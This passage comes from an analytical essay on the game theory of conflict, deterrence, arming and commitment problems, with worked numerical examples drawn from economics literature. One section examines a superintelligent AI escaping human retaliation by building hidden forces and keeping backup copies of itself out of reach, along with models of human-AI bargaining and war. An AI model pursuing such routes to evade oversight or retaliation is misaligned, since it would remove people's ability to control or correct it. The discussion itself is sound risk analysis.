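The attacker spends less because weapons now achieve little, and the owner spends less because he is already fairly safe. At φ = 0.99 the two together waste 2 of the 100, compared with 50 when they are evenly matched. The attacker's probability of success in equilibrium is 1 − φ, so in the last row one attack in a hundred succeeds.

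Better defences cut the attacker's payoff from 25 to almost nothing, so someone who owns nothing and lives by raiding would oppose them. But if two neighbours each own property worth 100 and could raid each other, both gain from better defences. Each is an owner in one contest and an attacker in the other, and his combined payoff rises from 50 at φ = 0.5 to 82 at φ = 0.9 and 98 at φ = 0.99. Both gain because the chance to steal that each gives up was worth less to him than his own safety.

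Spending can be low either because property is secure or because defending it is nearly hopeless. The formula gives the same joint spending of 18 at φ = 0.9 and at φ = 0.1, but at φ = 0.1 the owner loses nine times in ten.

### Weapons and walls

Even at φ = 0.99, both sides buy some arms and the attacker sometimes succeeds. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, examined whether attacks could stop altogether. They distinguished offensive weapons, which people use to take property, from fortifications, which only protect it. They found that, under some conditions, there is an equilibrium in which nobody puts resources into offensive weapons and property is fully secure.

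A simplified version shows how this can happen. An owner with property worth 100 first spends H on fortifications. An attacker sees them and decides how much to spend on weapons, G. The owner keeps the share

H/(H + θG)

where θ is the effectiveness of a unit of weapons relative to a unit of fortification. At θ = 0.1, an attacker needs ten units of weapons to match each unit of wall.

The attacker's first small purchase of weapons returns 100θ/H per unit spent, and further purchases return less. If the owner's defence spending, H, is at least 100θ, the attacker gains nothing by arming and does not attack. The owner can therefore buy complete security for 100θ, but he may prefer to spend less and accept some theft. If he spends less than 100θ, his payoff after the attacker responds is 10√(H/θ) − H, which rises with H until H reaches 25/θ. When θ is 0.5 or less, he reaches full deterrence by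 that point, so he does best to deter every attack.

| Effectiveness of weapons, θ | Owner spends on walls | Attacker spends on weapons | Share the owner keeps | Owner's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.8 | 31 | 23 | 63% | 31 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 90 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 99 |

Attacks have stopped completely in the last three rows, so burglary counts alone would show no difference between them, but security costs 50 in one and 1 in another. At θ = 0.5 the owner's defence bill is twice what it was when weapons and walls were equally effective, because walls are now effective enough to be worth building high but not effective enough to make defence cheap.

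Two neighbours who each own 100 and could raid each other gain nothing when θ falls from 1 to 0.5. At θ = 1, each nets 25 from defending his own property and 25 from raiding. At θ = 0.5, nobody raids and each nets 50 from his own property. Between those values they are worse off, and at θ = 0.67 each nets about 44. They gain only when θ falls below 0.5 and defence takes fewer resources. Grossman and Kim likewise describe the relation between welfare and the security of property as complex.

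The owner must also commit to his defence before the attacker decides. If both choose at the same time, there is no equilibrium without weapons, because an owner who expected no attack would save money by not building a wall, and the attacker would then arm. With θ = 0.1, each side would spend about 8.3, or 16.5 together. If the owner moves first, total spending falls to 10, all of it his, and the attacks end. A visible wall that is hard to take down is therefore worth more to its owner than an equally strong defence that he could quietly dismantle.

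A fixed cost of attacking makes deterrence even cheaper. If a raider has to spend 4 before he can start, in addition to his weapons, the owner needs a wall costing only 64θ instead of 100θ, because he can ignore small raids and only has to deter the more profitable ones. A fixed cost equal to 4% of the prize therefore reduces the cost of full security by 36%. In the theft game, a cost of trying made honesty worthwhile even with an imperfect lock, and here it also lets the owner spend less on defence.

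### Paying to deter over generations

Money spent on walls cannot go into farms or workshops. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Predation and Accumulation*, model two dynasties over time, one a potential predator and the other its prey. Each generation inherits wealth and divides it among consumption, productive capital and either weapons or fortifications.

When the predators are poor compared with their prey, the prey do better to tolerate some theft than to prevent it. But theft makes the predators richer relative to the prey. Over the generations, the prey's property becomes less secure and their productive capital grows more slowly, until one generation finds it worthwhile to build enough fortifications to deter attack. That generation's property is then safe, but it accumulates capital more slowly than the earlier generations that tolerated theft.

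Deterrence goes with slower growth partly because people turn to it when the threat has become serious. Suppose a family with 100 spends 5 on guards and loses another 5 to raiders, leaving 90. The grandchildren also have 100, but face stronger raiders who would take 40. If they spend 30 on walls that keep the raiders out, they have 70 left. That is less than their grandparents had, but more than the 60 they would have if they went on tolerating the theft.

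Growth figures can therefore be a poor guide to how well a defence works. A family that has just built a wall may be growing more slowly than an unprotected one whose enemies are still weak. It is more useful to compare the family with how it would have fared without the wall, though this is harder to observe.

### The arms that peace requires

In theory, the threat of retaliation in a repeated game can keep the same peace without the expense. Two people who share a prize of 100 could both disarm, each threatening to arm for ever if the other cheats. With the payoffs from Buchanan's problem, T = 100, R = 50 and P = 25, the cooperation threshold is 50/75, or 0.67. Players patient enough to meet this threshold don't need weapons or walls.

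Less patient players can still keep the peace if each stays partly armed. A cheat who secretly builds up his forces then faces some resistance, so he gains less. The following table uses the ratio form with m = 1 and assumes that any cheating leads to a permanent arms contest in which each side nets 25.

| Arms each side keeps in peacetime | Payoff per round of peace | Most a cheat can net in one round | δ* |
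|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 49 | 81 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 46 | 64 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 41 | 49 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 34 | 36 | 0.18 |

Even a small force of 4 units on each side lowers the threshold substantially, from 0.67 to 0.46, while reducing the peaceful payoff by 8%. This loss rises quickly at lower discount factors.

Garfinkel (1990), in *Arming as a Strategic Investment in a Cooperative Equilibrium*, was more pessimistic about disarmament. In a model where nations also consume and invest, threats and punishments generally do not support complete disarmament, and military spending can rise and fall with the economy. Patient players can disarm in the simple game in the table, so the result depends on what else the model includes. In both models, countries can cooperate and still keep armies. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, describes how two equal states that accumulate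 weapons over time may similarly stop at the first level of arms at which a sudden "break out" would gain too little to be worth trying.

These peacetime forces can make war more attractive. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can agree to limit their arms, but only while neither would rather go to war. A state that spends heavily on deterrence gets less out of peace, which makes attacking more attractive, so its rival needs more arms to deter it. That extra spending makes peace worth less to the rival too, so the first state needs more arms in turn.

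In a made-up example, the cost of arms doubles the amount each state needs to deter attack. Suppose peace is worth 50 to each state, minus 1 for each unit of arms it buys. Attacking is worth 60, minus 2 for each unit the other state has, with no deduction for the attacker's own arms because victory would end its need for an army. If arms cost nothing, 5 units each would be enough to deter attack. But buying 5 units lowers the value of peace to 45, so each state now needs 7.5 units to deter the other, which lowers the value of peace further. The process stops at 10 units each, when peace and attack are both worth 40.

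Making defences more effective reduces this spending more than proportionally. If each unit of arms took 4 off the value of attacking, twice as much as before, the two states would need only 3.3 units each, and their spending would fall by two thirds. If each unit took off only 1, no amount of arms would keep the peace, because each unit would reduce the value of peace as much as the value of attacking.

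In the usual account of the security dilemma, states that want only to keep their own territory arm themselves because they are unsure whether others want to take it. In Fearon's model, states would overspend even without this uncertainty. Making attacks less likely to succeed could remove this overspending, but reassuring rivals would not. Fearon also assumes that arms help states get their way in other disputes. A state with perfectly safe borders might therefore keep an army for bargaining, in which case blocking invasion would save only part of its military budget.

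When peace requires heavy spending on arms, it can also reverse the usual effect of patience, which is to support cooperation. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a side that cares a lot about the future may prefer to fight, since victory can improve its position for years. Suppose two equal sides each spend 25 per round on arms and split 100 peacefully. A war would destroy 80 of this round's 100, but the winner would take everything from then on and need no army. Each side would lose 40 on average now and gain 25 in every later round, so war is worthwhile if δ is above 0.62. If staying secure cost each side only 5 per round, ending the need for defence would save less, and war would be worthwhile only if δ were above 0.89.

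### Who pays for security

The owner of a wall usually pays for it, and in the simplified game he has good reason to, because he receives the whole benefit. Shared security is harder to finance. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012), in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, studied two sides whose institutions protect part of their income from dispute. The two can arm and fight over the rest or settle peacefully.

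Suppose two countries have a joint income of 200, all of it open to dispute, and they divide it in proportion to their arms. Each spends 50 on arms. If a treaty makes 20 of the 200 secure, each saves 5. A treaty that costs 8 per round to run is worth having because the countries together save 10, but neither would pay for it alone to save only 5. They have to share the cost, so they need some cooperation before they have the security that is supposed to help them cooperate.

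Norms can save money without a treaty. If the two countries always split disputed income equally, whatever arms they have, neither gains bargaining power by arming. They could keep the same peace and the same shares and save the entire 100. Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that societies can be equally secure while spending very different amounts on security. But the norm alone is fragile, because if neither country is armed, one can secretly buy a few weapons, start a war and take whatever the fighting does not destroy. An equal split is safe from this only if war would destroy at least half of the disputed income. Institutions that secure the income avoid the problem because they leave less to fight over.

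In the four decades before the First World War, French and German forces repeatedly confronted each other across a border that people now cross without checks. Garfinkel and colleagues give this example, and attribute part of the change to institutions that began with the coal and steel union and grew into the European Union. The example shows that a costly confrontation can end without either country moving its army closer to the border. It doesn't show how much of the saving came from those institutions, because the two countries also became allies against the Soviet Union. Both countries also kept their armies.

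Once walls are good enough to deter every attack, further improvements can save only what the owner still spends on the wall, whoever pays for the improvements. In the wall-building game, reducing θ from 0.5 to 0.1 saves the owner 40 per round. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 saves 9, and making the property perfectly secure at no further cost would save only 1 more. An owner who pays 5 per round for that last step loses money unless he has much more than 100 to protect.

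The value of a defence that is bought once and lasts for years also depends on the buyer's patience. A saving of 40 per round is worth 400 in total at δ = 0.9 but only 80 at δ = 0.5, and the buyer should be willing to pay up to that total at the start. The threat of retaliation restrains impatient people least, and they are also the least willing to pay in advance for a lasting defence, so they may need to rent one or have someone else build it.

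Whether blocking is cheaper than retaliation depends on the discount factor, δ. Suppose two neighbours own 50 each, and either can deter every theft by spending 5 per round on a wall (θ = 0.1). At δ = 0.3, deterring theft by retaliation, with the peacetime forces in the earlier table, would require them to spend about 10.5 each, so the wall saves them more than half. At a δ of about 0.43, the two methods cost the same. Above 0.67, the neighbours could live in peace without weapons, so spending 5 per round on a wall would make them no safer.

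This comparison somewhat favours retaliation, because it assumes that the neighbours trust each other to start peacefully and that they always notice cheating by the next round. If they are unsure of either, spending 5 on a wall may be sensible even for patient people. Walls become less worthwhile as they get more expensive. At θ = 0.5, each neighbour would have to spend 25 to be secure, which would leave him with 25, the same as he would get from a permanent arms contest.

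## Blocks that are imperfect or may not last

The most effective walls in the last section kept attackers out completely and lasted. Most real defences sometimes fail, and even a strong one can wear out or be defeated by a better weapon. These weaknesses may be enough for an attacker who can wait and needs to succeed only once.

If each attempt to get past a lock has a 1% chance of working, regardless of what happened before, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. It passes one half at the 69th attempt. If each attempt has only a 0.1% chance, the chance over 100 attempts falls to 9.5%, but over 1,000 attempts it is 63% again, and a program that guesses passwords could make that many in a second. Limiting the number of attempts is therefore a defence. If an account locks after five guesses with a 1% chance each, the guesser gets in less than 5% of the time.

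This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that one lock in 100 has a manufacturing defect, and that anyone can open a defective lock but nobody can open a sound one. A burglar who tries the same door 100 times still has only a 1% chance of getting in, but one who tries 100 different doors has a 63% chance of getting through at least one. Attackers who learn from their failures succeed more often than the formula predicts.

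Repeated attempts alone don't make stealing worthwhile. In the theft game, with q = 0.01, a prize of 4 and an attempt cost of 1, a thief who tries 100 times can expect one success worth 4, at a total cost of 100. Repeated attempts can be worthwhile if a single success is worth far more because the victim can never recover. After its bomb at a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in October 1984, the Irish Republican Army said that it needed to be lucky only once, while she would need to be lucky every time.

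### Betrayals that end the game

In a made-up example, each side gets 3 per round during peace. An attempt to overthrow the other side lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and has a 0.01 probability of working. If it works, the attacker gets 6 in every later round, and the loser can do nothing about it.

Victory adds 3 per round from the next round onwards, which is worth 3δ/(1 − δ), or 27 at δ = 0.9 and 297 at δ = 0.99. If a failed attempt has no consequence, the expected gain from trying is a hundredth of this, or 0.27 for the less patient player and 2.97 for the more patient one. Making an attempt also lowers the player's payoff by 1, so only the more patient player attacks. Attacking becomes worthwhile when the discount factor exceeds about 0.97. Patience usually discourages betrayal because patient players care more about future retaliation. Here there is no retaliation, so patience only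 increases the value of winning.

Attacking no longer makes sense if the victim notices a failed attempt and responds with hostility that leaves the attacker with 1 per round for ever. At δ = 0.99, losing 2 in every later round lowers the attacker's total discounted payoff by 198. The chance of this is 99%, so the expected loss is about 196, against an expected gain of 2.97.

| Success probability, q | Attack pays above this δ if failure has no consequence | Attack pays above this δ if failure brings 1 per round for ever |
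|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | Never |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | Never |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | Never |

Without any block, the threat of punishment deters no one, because every attack succeeds and a beaten victim can't punish anyone. Blocking keeps the victim able to retaliate, and the threat of retaliation deters patient attackers, whom an imperfect block alone would not deter. When q is below 0.4, an attacker's expected loss exceeds the expected gain at every discount factor, and greater patience makes attacking less attractive, as in the standard theory. At q = 0.01, the victim needs only a 2% chance of noticing each failed attack to deter attackers of any patience.

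This assumes that hostility also ends the attacks. If the attacker can keep trying at the same odds, he gets only 1 per round while he waits, but he will eventually succeed. At δ = 0.99, peace is worth 300 to him, and hostility with an attempt in every round is worth about 298. Hostility is then barely worse for him than peace, so the first attack is worthwhile after all. The victim can restore the deterrent by improving the lock after the first failed attack. If q falls below about 0.002, further attempts aren't worth making, and the attacker faces the full penalty.

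### When a longer future favours war

As the last section described, patient rivals may fight because the winner no longer has to pay for arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas calculate how destructive a war must be to deter them, in a model with two periods, today and the future. In each period, both sides arm and then either settle or fight over a resource. War destroys part of the resource in both periods. The winner takes the rest and the loser disappears. The two sides can agree on how to divide today's resource, but they can't commit to limiting their arms later.

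Let s be the share of the resource that survives a war, and m the effectiveness of arms in the ratio form. Both sides prefer war when

s > (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δm/2)

If the players don't care about the future at all, they never fight, because war always destroys something. At m = 1 and δ = 0.5, they fight if more than 86% of the resource would survive. Raising δ to 1 lowers that threshold to 80%.

For example, let the resource be worth 100 in each period and let war destroy a tenth of it, with m = 1. A settlement gives each side 50 today. In the future, each gets another 50 but spends 22.5 on arms, which leaves 27.5. A war gives each side an even chance of winning 90 in both periods, or 45 per period on average. At δ = 0.2, settlement is worth 55.5 and war 54, so they settle. At δ = 0.5, settlement is worth 63.75 and war 67.5, so they fight. (Both figures leave out today's arms, which I treat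 as the same either way.)

Rivals spend less on arms when their arms are less effective. So at m = 0.2, even players who value the future as much as the present fight only if war destroys less than 5% of the resource.

Patience can also make conflict more wasteful when the sides have no option to settle. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that inefficiency in their model of conflict over time increases with how much the players value the future. It also increases with their initial resources, the potential growth of those resources and the effectiveness of conflict. An advantage that carries over to the next round can have this effect. If two sides contest a prize of 100 with m = 1, each spends 25 on arms. If the winner also starts that next round in a position worth 60 more than the loser's, each spends 25 + 15δ, which is 38.5 at δ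 = 0.9.

All of this is consistent with the theory of retaliation. Grim trigger assumes that the victim of a betrayal starts the next round as strong as before. If betrayal leaves the victim ruined or much weaker, the betrayer can expect to do better than the victim in later rounds, so caring about the future gives a player a reason to betray.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

A defence may work today and be useless in ten years, and both sides may foresee this. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) studies how expected changes in power lead to war. Because war destroys things, there is always some division of the territory that both sides would prefer to fighting. Powell argues that they may still fight because a side that is about to become stronger can't credibly promise to respect such a division later.

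Suppose two states contest territory that yields 100 per round. War would permanently reduce this to 80, all going to the winner. The rising state would win 30% of the time now, but 70% from the next round onwards. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 56 per round. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the full 100 this round. After that, the rising state could get 56 per round by fighting and won't accept less, which leaves at most 44 for the declining state. Fighting now is better for the declining state if δ is above 0.79.

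A permanent split of 60 for the declining state and 40 for the rising one would be better for both than a war today, which would give them 56 and 24. But the rising state would have no reason to keep the agreement once it could get 56 by force.

For very patient states, Powell's condition for war is

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and d is the share of the territory's value that war destroys. In the example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.2. If the rising state's chance increased by 20 percentage points instead of 40, the left side would be 0.16 and the declining state would not attack, however patient it was.

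*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives as a classic example the hypothesis that Germany's worry about Russia's growing power was a major cause of the First World War. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory is incomplete because it doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one state destroys the other.

Powell shows that an advantage from striking first works much like a coming shift in power. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike, which makes the rival stronger. If war destroys a fifth of the territory's value, two equal and patient states can't keep the peace when each would win more than 62.5% of the wars it started.

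A concession can also lead to further demands. If a state hands over a mountain pass, for example, its rival can use the stronger position to demand more. Small shifts in power need not lead to war. But when war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, a concession that raises the rival's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points can make very patient states fight. Giving up a strong defensive wall in a peace deal carries the same risk.

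Defences that make attacks less likely to succeed can prevent war during a shift in power. Suppose attackers in the earlier example win 10 percentage points less often, whichever side attacks. The declining state can then expect 48 per round if it attacks now, but it can keep 52 if it waits, because its rival's later attack would also be less likely to succeed. Even very patient states then stay at peace. But the defences have to last. If the declining state expects its own defences to become useless next year, and its rival's defences are already weak, it has the same reason to attack now as before.

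Lasting defences also cost money to maintain. Grossman (2004), in *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes*, asks when two states can settle a border dispute by promising not to attack each other. In his model, money spent on attack is more effective than money spent on walls or on a counterattack. The states can trust each other's promises without walls if spending on a counterattack is at least 41% as effective as spending on attack. Otherwise they have to fortify the border, and peace is worth having only if the walls cost less than mobilising for war.

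If the territory is worth 100, a war would cost the two states a combined 50. When walls are half as effective as attack and counterattacks are weak, the states need to spend about 34 on walls, so a fortified peace is cheaper. But this figure is for walls that last forever. If repairs and replacements add half as much again, the total rises to about 51, and at least one state would rather fight. Grossman includes the wear and obsolescence of fortifications among the factors that affect whether states can settle peacefully.

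### Cheats who fear exposure

When complete security is impractical, it may be enough to catch cheats some of the time. Cryptographers have worked out a precise version of this idea for secure computation, in which parties who distrust each other calculate a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private data. Protocols that stop every kind of cheating take a lot of computation. Protocols that rely on everyone following the rules take much less but give weak protection. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed a standard in between, which protects against "covert adversaries" who are willing to cheat but don't want to get caught.

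The deterrence factor, ε, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strong the protection is. If a way of cheating could succeed with probability p, the honest parties catch it with a probability of at least ε × p. They do this partly through spot checks, in which one party prepares several scrambled copies of the calculation and the other opens all but one to check them, then uses the last. With ten copies, someone who rigs one has a 1 in 10 chance of escaping this check because the other party left that copy closed. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, three copies and a matching level of protection elsewhere give an ε of 0.5, and ten give about 0.9.

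Aumann and Lindell also distinguish catching a cheat from stopping him. In one version of their standard, a cheat learns the other party's secrets even if he is caught, which they compare to letting bank robbers keep the money after their arrest. In a stronger version, a cheat who is caught learns nothing. If the secrets are worth 100 and the chance of being caught, ε, is 0.9, the penalty needed to deter cheating is above about 111 in the weaker version and about 11 in the stronger one.

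*Calling Out Cheaters* extends the method so that an honest party who detects cheating also gets a certificate that proves it to outsiders, such as a judge. Dishonest parties can't forge a certificate to frame someone innocent. The paper argues that even a small ε would then discourage cheating, because public humiliation or legal trouble is much worse than being caught privately. This is plausible for a bank or a government, but less so for someone who can return under another name.

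In Aumann and Lindell's standard, the chance of detection rises with the chance that the cheating works, not with how much the cheat takes. In *Multipolar Civilisation Depends on Maintaining an Attacker's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, Naci Cankaya thinks deterrence works especially well when larger and more frequent attacks are more likely to come to light. Cankaya argues that rivals can create an "attacker's dilemma", in which attacking is against the attacker's own interest. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *AI security discourse explores attacker's dilemma vs. defender's advantage*, they can do so by making attackers more likely to get caught or by stopping them before they benefit. The essay disputes the common view that attackers usually have the advantage, so that rivals do best to strike first unless a more powerful authority keeps order.

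Suppose a thief can try to take any amount up to 100, and his percentage chance of getting caught equals that amount. If caught, he gets nothing and pays a fine of 50. His best choice is to try for 25, which earns him 6.25 on average. If he tries for 50, he breaks even on average, and if he tries for more, he loses. A chance of detection that rises with the amount therefore deters large thefts but not small ones. A fine of 100 would deter thefts of every size.

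Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's risk of exposure. If each attempt carries a 1% risk, 100 attempts carry a 63% risk, so someone who needs many tries to beat a strong block has to stay hidden through all of them. Everyone notices a successful coup, but by then the victims may be unable to punish it. To deter an attack that would end the game, defenders therefore need to detect the preparations or the failed attempts.

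### A rival that can hide or survive retaliation

One commenter on Cankaya's essay objected that the attacker's dilemma no longer holds if a rival is, or controls, a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human. The dilemma assumes that victims can monitor everywhere an attack might come from, survive the attack, and punish the attacker. A superintelligent AI might invent weapons that nobody has prepared for, and it could build up its forces underground or in space without human accomplices who might talk. If it kept backup copies of itself out of reach, it might have little to fear from retaliation. The commenter allowed that the dilemma might hold among less capable AI systems, but doubted that this stage would last long.

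The objection is sound if an AI has these abilities, because they remove the conditions that deterrence depends on. In the game-ending attack example, a patient attacker whose failures go unnoticed does best to keep trying, even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success. If retaliation lowers its payoff by only 0.1 per round instead of 2, its rivals need to notice about 30% of its failures to deter it, instead of 2%. New weapons could be an even greater problem, because they increase the chance of success by an amount that defenders may not know.

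It is less clear that an AI would acquire all these abilities before anyone could stop it. The commenter offers possible scenarios but no evidence that they are likely. Building hidden factories takes time and materials, and an AI that had just started would still be vulnerable to retaliation. Its rivals might also have capable AI systems to help them look for it. The objection is therefore more convincing if one system quickly gets far ahead than if several advance together.

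*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) gives a more formal reason to doubt that retaliation would remain effective. In its bargaining model, the outcome depends on how much damage people can do relative to what the AI could produce. Suppose the AI no longer needs people and doesn't care about them, and people need 5% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. A bargain can leave them better off than that only if they could destroy more than 5% of the AI's potential output. The ability to destroy 10 units would be enough against an AI that could produce 100, but not against one that could produce 1,000. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that AI systems will come to need people less and that the damage people can do will shrink in relative terms.

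Rapid progress could also create Powell's commitment problem. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, warns that sudden jumps in capability could make it hard for AI systems and humans to strike credible bargains. He proposes measuring AI capabilities better and capping improvements in them.

Slower change does help in the example of the two states. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 30% to 50% and then to 70% over two rounds, the declining state attacks only if δ is above 0.89, compared with 0.79 when the whole increase comes at once. The rising state has an extra round in which it can make concessions to keep the peace while its rival's option of fighting gets worse. A sufficiently patient declining state would still attack at the start.

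## Stronger and weaker players in the models

The neighbours in the theft game were equally good at stealing. If one succeeds more often than the other, they no longer have the same reasons not to steal, and a better lock can help or hurt cooperation depending on whose house it protects.

### Theft between unequal neighbours

Let q_s be the strong neighbour's chance of success and q_w the weak neighbour's. As before, a successful thief gains g, the victim loses ℓ, and every attempt costs c. An attempt brings the strong neighbour q_s g − c on average. The feud that follows costs him q_w ℓ per round, which is the average damage the weak neighbour can do to him. His threshold under grim trigger is therefore

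δ* = (q_s g − c)/(q_w ℓ)

The weak neighbour's threshold has the same form with q_s and q_w swapped. The table uses the earlier numbers (g = 4, ℓ = 5, c = 1) and gives the weak neighbour a 30% chance of success.

| Strong neighbour's success probability, q_s | His gain from one attempt | His payoff per round of feuding | Weak neighbour's payoff per round of feuding | Strong neighbour's δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
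| 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 | −4.3 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −2.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.05 | 0 |

A discount factor can't be higher than 1, so in the first row no amount of patience is enough. The strong neighbour gets 1.1 per round from a permanent feud and nothing from peace, so the threat of a feud doesn't deter him. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because one player prefers mutual betrayal to mutual cooperation. The weak neighbour would keep the peace at almost any discount factor, but peace requires both of them. Retaliation can restrain the strong neighbour only when q_s is below about 0.63.

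### Whose house gets the lock

A lock on the weak neighbour's house makes cooperation possible by lowering q_s, the chance that the strong neighbour's theft succeeds. If the lock reduces q_s from 0.9 to 0.5, the two can cooperate at any discount factor above 0.67. If it reduces q_s to 0.25, the strong neighbour has nothing to gain from stealing.

If the lock improves further and the strong neighbour's chance of success falls below 0.25, he loses by stealing, even in revenge. The weak neighbour then has no retaliation to fear. He still succeeds 30% of the time, and on average he gains 0.2 per attempt while his neighbour loses 1.5. A slightly better lock on the strong neighbour's house solves this by lowering the weak neighbour's chance of success, q_w, below 0.25 as well.

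A lock only on the strong neighbour's house can destroy an existing peace, because that peace depends on the weak neighbour's ability to hurt him by stealing back. Suppose q_s = 0.5 and q_w = 0.3 at first, where the threshold is 0.67. As the strong neighbour improves his lock, q_w falls and the threshold rises, reaching 0.80 at q_w = 0.25. At q_w = 0.24, the weak neighbour loses money by stealing back, so he stops. The strong neighbour can then steal in every round, gaining 1 each time, and no discount factor makes him stop.

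Equal protection for both doesn't necessarily help either. If the neighbours start at 0.9 and 0.3 and new locks halve both chances, the strong one still gains 0.8 per attempt, and the weak one can no longer retaliate. Peace begins only when the locks stop at least 72% of the attempts that used to succeed, because the strong neighbour's thefts then stop paying. Neighbours who are closer in strength can go through a dangerous stretch in the middle:

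| Successful thefts that the new locks stop | q_s | q_w | Strong neighbour's δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.24 | No peace |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the third row, the weak neighbour has just lost his reason to retaliate, while the strong one still gains a little from stealing. Someone who gradually installs the same locks everywhere could therefore see relations improve, then collapse, then recover.

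A weak neighbour who can't steal back may still be able to stop trading. If trade is worth h per round to the strong neighbour, and he can go on stealing after it ends, he refrains from stealing when δ is at least (q_s g − c)/h. With q_s = 0.45 and h = 2, that threshold is 0.4. But h includes only the value he couldn't replace by trading with someone else. If he could get 1.5 of the 2 elsewhere, h would be 0.5, and stealing would be worthwhile at any discount factor.

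### When the poorer side fights harder

The models so far fix each player's strength. When players choose how much to spend on arms, the side that starts with fewer resources may end up just as strong. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain this using the guns-versus-butter model, where the two sides contest everything they produce.

Suppose a rich side has 140 units, a poor side has 60, and m = 1, so a side's chance of winning equals its share of the arms. In equilibrium, each side buys 50 units of arms, which is 83% of the poor side's resources but 36% of the rich side's. They produce 100 units between them, and each can expect half. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this tendency the "paradox of power". A side that can produce little has less to gain from producing and more to gain from fighting over what its rival makes.

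The poor side gains relative to the rich side, though it may still be worse off than with secure property. Here it expects 50, but it could have kept 60 in a secure peace. If arms were less effective, with m = 0.5, each side would buy about 33 units of arms and expect about 67, so the poor side would do better under anarchy.

The two sides arm equally only if the gap in their resources isn't too wide. At m = 1 the poor side needs more than a third of the rich side's resources, and at m = 0.5 more than a fifth. With 180 units against 20, the poor side puts everything into arms, but the rich side has 43 units of arms to its 20. The poor side wins about 32% of the time, far more than its tenth of the resources, but the rich side is still clearly stronger. Hirshleifer called this the weak form of the paradox. Equal arming also requires both sides to be indifferent to risk and their products to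 be interchangeable. If the sides dislike risk, or their products complement each other, more resources generally bring more power.

Differences in productivity have a stronger effect. Skaperdas (2005) notes in *Anarchy* that a country that is bad at producing butter gives up less butter for each gun, so it has a comparative advantage in guns. Suppose two countries have 100 units of resources each, and one makes 4 units of butter per unit of resources while the other makes 1. With m = 1, the less productive country produces twice as many arms and can expect 167 units of butter, against 83 for its rival. With secure property, it would have 100 and its rival 400. If both countries had started at 1 unit of butter per unit of resources and one had then quadrupled its productivity, that country's expected payoff would have risen by 33 and its rival's by 117.

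Skaperdas gives the historical example of the tribal federations of Central Asia that conquered richer settled states from Rome to China. The conquests fit the model, though they would also fit the simpler explanation that herders had better cavalry. He warns against taking the model's result literally, since productive countries are sometimes also powerful, and other assumptions about production can reverse the result. He also cites Gonzalez, who found conditions under which a country would turn down a better technology, even if it were free, because adopting it would put the country at a disadvantage.

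### Cooperation under domination

A side that doesn't arm may still choose to work with one that does. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, argued that two parties can avoid conflict even when they meet only once, and can cooperate even when one dominates the other.

A made-up example shows how both can happen. Two players have 10 units each. The productive one makes 2 units of butter from each unit of resources, and the other makes 1. They divide the butter according to the formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference in arms:

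p₁ = 1/(1 + eᵏ⁽ᴳ₂ ⁻ ᴳ₁⁾)

Here k measures how effective arms are. If neither player has any, each gets half the butter. The first unit of arms then raises a player's share by about k/4, or about 7.5k units when there are 30 units of butter to divide. The less productive player loses half a unit of butter by making it, since he would have received only half of what he gave up. He therefore stays unarmed if k is below 0.067. The productive player gives up twice as much butter for each unit of arms, so he stays unarmed until k reaches about 0.12.

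| Effectiveness of arms, k | Productive player's arms | Other player's arms | Total butter | Productive player gets | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.4 | 25.6 | 10 | 15.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Cooperation is complete in the top row and absent in the bottom one. In between, one player works full time and the other splits his time between work and weapons. The unarmed player accepts this because arming himself would lose him more output than it would win back. There is no agreement, no future round and no fighting, but the armed player takes 61% of the output while contributing 22% of it.

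Making arms less effective helps both players at first. When k falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the productive player's payoff doubles and the dominant player's rises by more than half. When k falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the productive player gains another 5, but the dominant player loses 0.6. The dominant player would welcome the first improvement in defence but oppose the second. At either of the lower values of k, he would also oppose secure property, because it would leave him with only the 10 units he can make himself.

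### Buying the strong player's consent

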